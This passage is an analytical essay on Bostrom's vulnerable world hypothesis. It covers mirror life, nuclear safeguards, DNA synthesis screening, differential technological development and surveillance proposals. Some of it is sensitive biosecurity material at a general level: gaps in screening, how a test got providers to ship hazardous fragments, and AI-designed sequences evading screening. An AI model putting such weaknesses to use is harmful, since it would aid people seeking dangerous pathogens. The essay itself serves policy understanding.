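A narrow ban requires somebody to know what to forbid. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom relies too heavily on the image of drawing balls at random from an urn. He thinks steering invention at its source makes more sense than waiting for a dangerous technology and then watching everybody who might use it. He proposes mapping the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. People could then identify the dangerous technologies, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them.

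Ćirković answers the complaint that relinquishment looks unpromising with the example of a broken-down car. Repair looks hopeless to an owner faced with tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic doesn't need to know every part, because she has a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković thinks it must always be possible to map technology in this way, since engineers test and improve even a brilliant invention in steps they can explain. Forecasters already use patent analysis and structured surveys of experts, and one group has ranked technologies for the aerospace industry with a method that allows for imprecise and conflicting criteria. Exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow future engineers to build, could extend the map further.

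Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of possible inventions is too complex to map, and answers that experts have often been wrong to call something impossible. Orville Wright, for instance, said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such examples do not show that mapping will work. They also count against him, because they show experts failing at the kind of forecasting his map requires. Nielsen's example is closer to the subject. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. He was competent, but the bomb depended on newer physics than he knew.

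The mechanic also has the advantage of having seen many cars break down, while nobody has seen a black ball. A partial map could still help where a danger follows from science that people already understand. Its makers would have to be careful with it, because a detailed guide to the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build one.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life, which nobody has yet made, is the main current example of a danger that scientists identified in advance and do not want anyone to create. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Natural DNA is right-handed, and natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules and should, in theory, live and multiply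 like an ordinary bacterium.

This difference from other life once seemed to make mirror life safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, presented mirror life as a contained system that would not affect natural organisms. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the foundation awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design and build mirror cells.

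*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how some of the same scientists turned against the idea. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly warned in 1992 that natural organisms would be unable to attack mirror ones, but synthetic biologists did not take the threat seriously. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, recalls that no immunologist attended the 2019 meeting with him. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the danger with funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in infectious disease, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him.

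Over the next two years a growing group of researchers tried and failed to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass joined them, as did Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding. On 12 December 2024 Adamala and 37 colleagues, two of them Nobel laureates, published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The change of mind carries some weight because several of the 38 were arguing against their own research programme.

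Their case rests on the lack of a practical defence. Immune systems detect many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them. They concluded that the environment contains enough nutrients without handedness to sustain mirror bacteria, although laboratory organisms usually do badly in the wild and many of the authors had at first expected mirror bacteria to starve there. They also considered making mirror viruses to attack mirror bacteria, but judged that these would probably not be enough. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass says that none of the authors could think of a countermeasure that would save the biosphere. The technical report says that countermeasures might give "limited or localized protection", as quoted in The Week's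 *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks*. A drug that cured human patients, for example, would not protect wild plants and animals.

Nobody can test these predictions on a mirror bacterium without making one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but describes the evidence about immune systems as less certain. Some carbohydrates on the surfaces of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants laboratories to check how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which they could do without making progress towards creating a mirror organism.

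In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass ask scientists not to develop mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research and compare this exception to the limits on work with live smallpox virus. They want research on small mirror molecules to continue freely, because these may make longer-lasting drugs and chemists can produce them without a mirror organism. JCVI, where Glass works, also calls for oversight of enabling technologies and raw materials, and says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no beneficial application that would offset the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed and were in use when experts raised the alarm. No one has mirror bacteria yet,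 so a ban would not require anyone to give them up.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. He compares the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. The comparison is weak, because transistors turned out to be enormously useful and societies can recover from cybercrime. His point about survival is more serious, because the central danger disappears if he is right. The authors' answer to it is their judgement about nutrients and predators.

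### Where a ban would begin

Most of the remaining dispute is about how early to stop. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. She thinks the path from there to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome because it might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. He also hopes mirror-image research will yield enzymes that break down plastics, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Participants in a 2026 workshop at the US National Academies suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, but they also described work on guidelines as premature.

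A ban on the last step alone would sacrifice almost nothing, but it would leave little room for error. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs and fear that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, warns that progress on the components could reduce the cost of making an organism and increase the number of people able to attempt it. Banning the mirror ribosome would give more warning but prevent some medical research. The stagnation objection therefore applies, on a small scale, whenever a ban is moved to an earlier stage of research.

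In February 2025, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California drafted an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The British public funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026, Fady was still disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. The next month, the UN board called for a global forum to define red lines. The discussion continued at a conference in Singapore on 28 September, according to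 kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

These steps cut off money and establish a norm, but they do not bind a government or a rich individual who disagrees. In Think Global Health, several of the scientists behind the warning say that their own restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy. Kalra and colleagues recommend legislation, treaties and early talks with China. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A mirror organism that spread through the biosphere would harm its makers too, so a second programme would only add another chance of disaster. The promise would be harder to make about an ordinary weapon, which might give a rival an advantage. A government might still develop mirror life if it disbelieved the scientists or thought that it could control the organism.

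### Why secrecy fails

The campaign against mirror life has been public since the *Science* article appeared. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials are available worldwide, the expertise is spread across many countries, and rivals who cannot see one another's work may assume the worst. The risk of openness is acceptable here because no one can make a mirror bacterium with current technology. Openness would be more dangerous if the subject were an easily made bomb. Nielsen, writing about the risks of artificial superintelligence, points out that the most direct way to convince people of a danger is to describe a concrete path to it, which sensible people hesitate to do.

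Szilard faced this difficulty in 1939, after physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. He asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish experiments related to a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's group published that spring, and Szilard and Fermi then released their own results. From 1940, American physicists held back important papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists were no longer appearing in the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

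An attempt to censor information can also confirm it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication in March, but the government's effort suggested that Morland was largely right. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. Morland's readers could not build a hydrogen bomb because they lacked the necessary materials and industry.

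Even without such clues, the unilateralist's curse makes a secret harder to keep as more people learn it. If 100 scientists know something and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will publish it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To bring that below 10 per cent, each scientist's chance would have to fall to about one in a thousand. Scientists can weaken the effect by agreeing to follow the majority's judgement, because their decisions are then no longer independent. That works only among people who know of one another. Szilard could not have made such an agreement with a stranger in another country who had the same idea.

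Bostrom calls censorship at best a stopgap because others can make the same discovery independently. Secrecy has worked better for engineering. A 1952 US law lets the government keep patents secret if publication would harm national security, and officials have applied such secrecy to laser enrichment. Sandberg finds that the system seems to have kept technologies out of the public domain, and that it reduced later invention even where the government lifted the secrecy. Secrecy is easier to maintain for an enrichment plant, which depends on practical knowledge that outsiders need years to reconstruct, than for the recipe in Bostrom's parable, which would fit in a short letter.

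### Banning possession

Once a technology exists, governments can still suppress it by banning possession, which allows the police to act before anyone uses it. A ban helps with a weapon that its owner must store, since inspectors have time to find it. It would do little against a mirror bacterium that had already escaped and begun to multiply.

A possession ban also requires the authorities to tell the banned object from ordinary goods. An enrichment plant is easy to identify because it is large and has few other uses. In Bostrom's parable, however, the weapon is made from household goods such as glass and batteries, so a ban on the weapon has to cover those goods too.

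## The case for regulating materials, access and the order of invention

Outside Bostrom's parable, most dangerous technologies need something that is hard to get, such as a rare material, a complicated machine, years of training or a component that only a few firms sell. People who favour regulation want to control that one thing and leave the rest of the field alone. If they are right, hospitals can keep their reactors and biologists can keep their synthetic genes, while most people who would misuse these technologies never get what they need.

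A choke point like this works if attackers need the controlled item, if few enough people supply it for a regulator to watch them all, and if suppliers can tell legitimate buyers from dangerous ones. The regulator then has to watch a few hundred suppliers instead of eight billion possible users. The choke point can also lie outside the technology. Sandberg gives the example of a 2006 law that stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, without restricting the betting itself. Some gamblers evaded the law, but no large market aimed at Americans developed. He finds that controls tend to fail when people badly want a technology or when it has many different developers and regulators.

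### Uranium and plutonium

Governments have applied this idea most thoroughly to the fissile material in nuclear bombs. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors, and to about 90 per cent for a typical bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant must separate it from the spent fuel. Sandberg notes that because the engineering is difficult, governments could restrict the raw materials, the processes and the key components even after the bomb was no longer secret.

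Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium. Safeguards cover nearly all of a state's nuclear material, including smaller amounts. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it needs further enrichment.

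Inspection works like a financial audit. A plant's operator records how much material arrives, leaves and stays. Inspectors check these records, weigh and measure some of the containers, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure the flow only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there depend heavily on the seals and cameras.

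An audit can also miss an undeclared plant. Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since asked states to sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

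In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. Five of them had tested one before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. This record somewhat overstates how well inspections work, because a government that wants a bomb is less likely to sign. Sandberg thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. The United States, for example, pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work in the 1970s. Pressure takes time, but fissile material is so difficult to produce that other governments usually have several years to notice a programme and object.

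Easier enrichment shortens that time. The first large American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers and used enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth as much. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Laser enrichment, which Bostrom wants to discourage, could make secret programmes easier still. Engineers can therefore weaken a choke point by improving a useful process, even if nobody breaks a rule.

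### DNA made to order

Biologists can obtain an organism's genes without a sample of it by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but somebody could also use it to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Microbiologists first built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and the work cost $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

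IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to laboratory safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A supplier can also tell from a DNA order who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for petri dishes identifies only the customer. DNA as long as a gene is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and about a tenth in the European Union.

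In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that a DNA provider screens each order by comparing it with sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If the provider finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who works for one of these companies, wants the government to make screening compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the customer.

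Voluntary screening has left large gaps. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider count of more than 700 DNA providers worldwide, of which only 69 have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. But a screening system may not work. In one test, investigators posed as an organisation that did not exist, and nearly all of the 38 providers they approached shipped hazardous fragments, including most of the members of the industry's own screening consortium. IFP reports that critics disputed the study's methods, but that several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate. It knows of no case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, which helps to explain why many providers see little reason to pay for checks.

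The American government first tied screening to research money in its 2024 framework, which required scientists with federal grants in the life sciences to buy only from providers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came about 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, grant holders must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to verify their customers, check all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.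 They must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. Bostrom would replace such machines with a few monitored companies, whereas the policy is meant to build the monitoring into the machines.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens is done without federal money. A future president could also change the policy. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would bind private providers too, and NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. Such a law has wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for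 one, whose signatories include DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of several leading AI companies.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) shows that other governments are at different stages. Britain published detailed but voluntary guidance in October 2024. New Zealand's bill has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though some of its largest providers screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would bind everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. It was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when members of Austria's upper house debated it. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) records that one member passed on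 the Austrian provinces' warning about giving the Commission ever more power.

A national rule can affect companies abroad. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, and foreign firms that want their business have to meet American conditions. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

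IFP's modelling suggests that when few providers screen, the careless ones make the careful ones almost useless. In the model, going from 10 to 20 per cent of providers changes little, but protection improves quickly once more than 50 or 60 per cent of them screen. IFP proposes a target of over 80 per cent. Much of the benefit depends on attackers not knowing which providers screen. When American cities adopted LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of providers that screen. The new American policy makes that advice hard to follow, because grant holders must know which suppliers have a certificate.

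The comparison with car thieves also makes screening look more effective than it is, because car thieves steal for money and can choose another crime, whereas a person determined to cause mass death may keep trying. Suppose that 80 per cent of providers screen and that nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a provider at random then has a 72 per cent chance of being stopped. If ten people each tried once, the chance that at least one would get the DNA is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96 per cent. Getting the DNA is only one step towards a weapon, and the reports and records might lead the police to some of the ten before they finished. Even so, screening at IFP's target would be a poor last line of defence, though still valuable as a filter.

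The filter also needs constant improvement. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI tools can now design sequences that resemble them less. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules built around a fixed list could soon become obsolete.

### The order of invention

IFP presents screening as a way to delay threats until vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are ready. This is an example of differential technological development, which means trying to develop protections before the dangers they guard against. Bostrom's original 2002 version of the principle was about risks of human extinction or permanent ruin, and he later extended it to lesser disasters.

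The principle does not require anyone to prevent an invention permanently. Suppose a weapon arrives 20 years before the defence against it, and each year of the gap carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the whole gap is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the gap shrinks to ten years, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, although both inventions still arrive. Delaying both by ten years would not shorten the gap. Bostrom thinks a general delay could still help if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions.

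Sandberg traces the idea back to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves. He also imagines histories in which inventions came in a different order. Nothing in particular prevented people from developing vaccines before long sea voyages, and if they had, the populations of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans. Somebody would still have had to vaccinate them, but the example shows that the order of inventions was partly an accident.

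Protection can take several forms. Engineers can make the dangerous thing itself safer, as they did in the 1960s by fitting American nuclear weapons with code locks. Sandberg adds that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may have set some codes to a row of zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often do little. Other inventions, such as vaccines, limit the harm without changing the danger itself. A third approach is to offer a substitute, as solar power does for fuels that warm the climate. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so early support made later panels cheaper for everyone, including people with no interest in the climate.

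Speeding up protection is also easier to organise than a ban. One dissenter can defeat a ban (the unilateralist's curse), but Sandberg points out that the same logic helps protective research. If nine funders wrongly reject a good project, the tenth can still pay for it.

The principle assumes that people can tell which inventions will protect, and they have often been wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable but thinks some are easy. For example, physicists knew long before the first atomic bomb that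 nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. People can also foresee more when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because they can watch what its early versions do.

A harder problem is that protective work can help attackers. Some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread from animal to animal, which would be a cheap way to stop diseases in wild populations before they reach people. But knowledge of how to engineer a virus that spreads is worrying, and Sandberg suggests looking for ways to deliver the vaccine without one. Some laboratories make pathogens more transmissible to learn how a pandemic might start, and an accident or a theft could start one. Even a missile shield could tempt its owner to strike first if the owner expected it to stop the retaliation. None of this applies to better ventilation or a stockpile of masks. This is a reason to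 choose protective projects carefully, starting with those from which an attacker can learn nothing.

### Making safety pay

As with DNA screening, whoever pays for protective work receives only a small part of the benefit. Nielsen thinks that existing markets supply too little safety for this reason. In his view, neither Bostrom nor the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who advocates the related idea of defensive acceleration, has explained how to bring the market into line with the principle. He would rather not leave everyone's safety to altruism.

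One remedy Nielsen discusses is a Pigouvian tax, which economists recommend when an activity harms people who have no say in it. The tax equals the harm, so the person who profits also bears the cost. If each unit of some product added a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the tax would be $1,000 a unit. Nielsen wonders about a danger tax on AI companies, which would resemble a carbon tax because much of the harm lies in the future. He also notes that AI models may benefit people who never pay for them, which makes the right rate harder to work out. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a record of such disasters from which to estimate the odds, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the tax will be too.

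A tax is better suited to Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many people each do a little damage for a small gain. He suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half the world's population into an action that would ruin civilization if that many people took it, and he takes this as a sign that appeals to conscience would fail. But a tax slightly larger than the saving would remove the temptation, provided that nearly every government imposed one. It would not stop a person who wants to destroy a city and does not care what it costs.

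Liability makes a company pay after harm has happened, so officials don't have to estimate the risk beforehand. It does little about the largest disasters, because a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a pandemic. Governments can require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power stations, though it also caps what their operators owe. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to its source. IFP notes that investigators would struggle to link misused DNA to the company that made it unless providers kept good records. The eight-year record-keeping rule in the new American policy could therefore make lawsuits more realistic, as well as helping the police.

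Licensing controls access before any harm is done, and Bostrom suggests it for amateur genetic engineering. He expects his proposed checks on laboratory staff to be most useful in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when only specialists with the right equipment can use it. Under the American policy, a violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their own staff. Such rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Mehta and Hopkins think that a competitive market in outside screening services would help smaller companies keep up. Screening costs are already falling. A study cited by IFP found that checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI, compared with $14.04 with a human reviewer.

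### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom supports many of these measures but denies that they add up to a general solution. Access controls fail for materials as common as the glass and batteries in his parable, and for any ingredient that too many parts of the economy need.

Bostrom also argues that partial measures help less than they seem to. Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, so nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a thousand or a million to devastate civilization. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers matters only in the narrow range of cases where the original number would have been just enough. Halving is a reduction of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so over a range of three to six orders it removes only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which is the figure Bostrom gives. He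 was writing about attempts to change people's motives, but the arithmetic is the same if a licence or a DNA check stops half of the attackers.

Regulators can answer that he is counting only the catastrophes that cross his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker would destroy one city, stopping half of them saves half the cities, whether or not civilization would have survived losing them all. Partial prevention also saves lives in smaller disasters. A British analysis that IFP cites put the benefit of compulsory DNA screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent, counting lives and economic losses.

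Delay also saves lives if people use the time to prepare. The Covid-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Controls that delayed an engineered pandemic by a few years would give governments time to stockpile masks, build vaccine factories and get better at detecting outbreaks. Bostrom agrees that gaining a little time can be worthwhile, but says it cannot solve the problem where a defence is far harder to develop than the weapon. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, there might never be a defence against them, and delay would only postpone attacks unless governments used the time to find a way to stop the people who would carry them out.

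## The case for universal surveillance and strong global governance

When anyone can make a weapon from common materials and nobody can defend against it, a society can still try to stop each attacker before the attack. Bostrom reaches this remedy by ruling out alternatives. He lists four ways to protect a civilization from black balls: restrict invention, change people's motives, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. Restricting invention works only if people know what to avoid and everyone complies, and access controls fail when the ingredients are easy to get.

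Changing people's motives would not be enough either. With some Type-1 weapons, a single willing person could devastate civilization, so persuading most of the apocalyptic residual to give up its aims would not help. Bostrom is more hopeful about Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments would have to change their attitudes. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b vulnerabilities, much of the world would have to become less selfish. If people who now yield to a temptation worth 1 per cent of their income held out until it was worth 2 per cent, they would avert only the disasters in which the gain fell between those two figures.

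That leaves policing and governance, which are both limited in the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom wants policing strong enough to stop even people whom no punishment would deter, and governance strong enough to bind even states that have strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

A weakness of the argument is that Bostrom rejects bans and access controls as general solutions because they would fail against some black balls, but describes policing and governance as they would be if they worked. A police force that stops nine attackers in ten is also a partial measure. His argument shows what a complete solution would have to achieve, but not that anyone could achieve it.

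He also does not conclude that anyone should try. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as monitoring scientists in some laboratories and improving protection for whistleblowers.

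### Which vulnerability needs which remedy

Policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because the attackers are individuals and small groups. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to police its inhabitants almost perfectly. Bostrom considers it unacceptable for any state to refuse, even a well-run democracy whose constitution protects privacy. He compares a state that refuses to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Protecting against such a pathogen therefore requires global governance as well as policing.

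Global governance is the remedy for Type-2a, in which governments themselves have a reason to strike. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, or it could keep its own arsenal to deter cheats. Better domestic surveillance might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

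Preventing a Type-2b catastrophe also depends mainly on global governance, since each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. In the case of worse global warming, courts can punish polluters afterwards, because emissions take years to build up and a few offenders who escape would do little harm. Bostrom's exception is a "runaway mob" that kills everyone who refuses to join and grows as it spreads, so police would have to break it up early.

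Neither policing nor global governance reliably prevents Type-0 accidents, although a world government could require longer safety reviews. Bostrom claims only that the two together would stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a hypothetical system called the High-tech Panopticon. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would upload encrypted video and sound, and software would identify what the wearer's hands were doing and which objects were nearby. If something looked suspicious, the software would send the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" could question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or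 the police.

People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigator needs to see them. Supervisors and other software monitor the officers. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers that a government might use the system for other purposes.

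How well surveillance would work depends on the weapon. If five people spend a year building a bulky device, the police have many chances to notice them. If someone only has to put a piece of metal between two sheets of glass and connect a battery, the police may have less than a minute, and the software has to distinguish that person from someone repairing a lamp.

Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on the measure of GDP, which he does not specify. In 2019, when his paper appeared, about 7.7 billion people were alive, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries (about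 $135 trillion). Market-rate GDP has since grown to roughly $120 trillion, which would put the same $140 a head just under 1 per cent on that measure too, but part of that growth is inflation, which would probably have raised the cost of the system as well.

Purchasing power parity is a reasonable measure for the wages of local officers, but less so for cameras and computers that countries buy on the world market. The global average also understates the burden on poor countries. Where the average income is $1,000 a year, $140 is 14 per cent of income, so richer countries would have to pay much of the bill. Bostrom also supposes only that the price may fall to $140, not that the system costs that little now.

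Still, money is not the main obstacle. At twice the $140 price, the system would cost about 2 per cent of world GDP, less than the world spends on its armed forces. Bostrom expects that at $140 it would save money even without preventing a catastrophe, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom imagines that a society without universal tags could use a cruder measure and lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support imprisoning "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter" after a few great cities had been ruined.

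Even that ratio would be difficult to achieve, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter, which makes 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, and that a test identifies all of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. To get down to a hundred innocent people per plotter, the test would have to flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and the authorities would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

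False alarms do less harm if they lead to questions instead of prison. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. At $140 each, tags for the 8 million people on the list would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the price of the universal system, but anyone the test missed would go unwatched.

The number of missed plotters matters more as the weapon becomes more destructive. If the police catch 99 per cent of the 8,000, 80 remain free. With one bomb each, they could destroy 80 cities, which would be horrifying but might not meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, 80 would be far too many. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the police could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each plotter, assuming that their failures are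 independent. They could miss fewer plotters by lowering the threshold for suspicion, but they would then flag even more innocent people.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of atomic weapons, which they thought had no defence. On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there could be "no adequate military defence" against these weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them (Hansard, 1945). At a meeting in Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, although the Soviet side had put the subject last on a long agenda (Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*).

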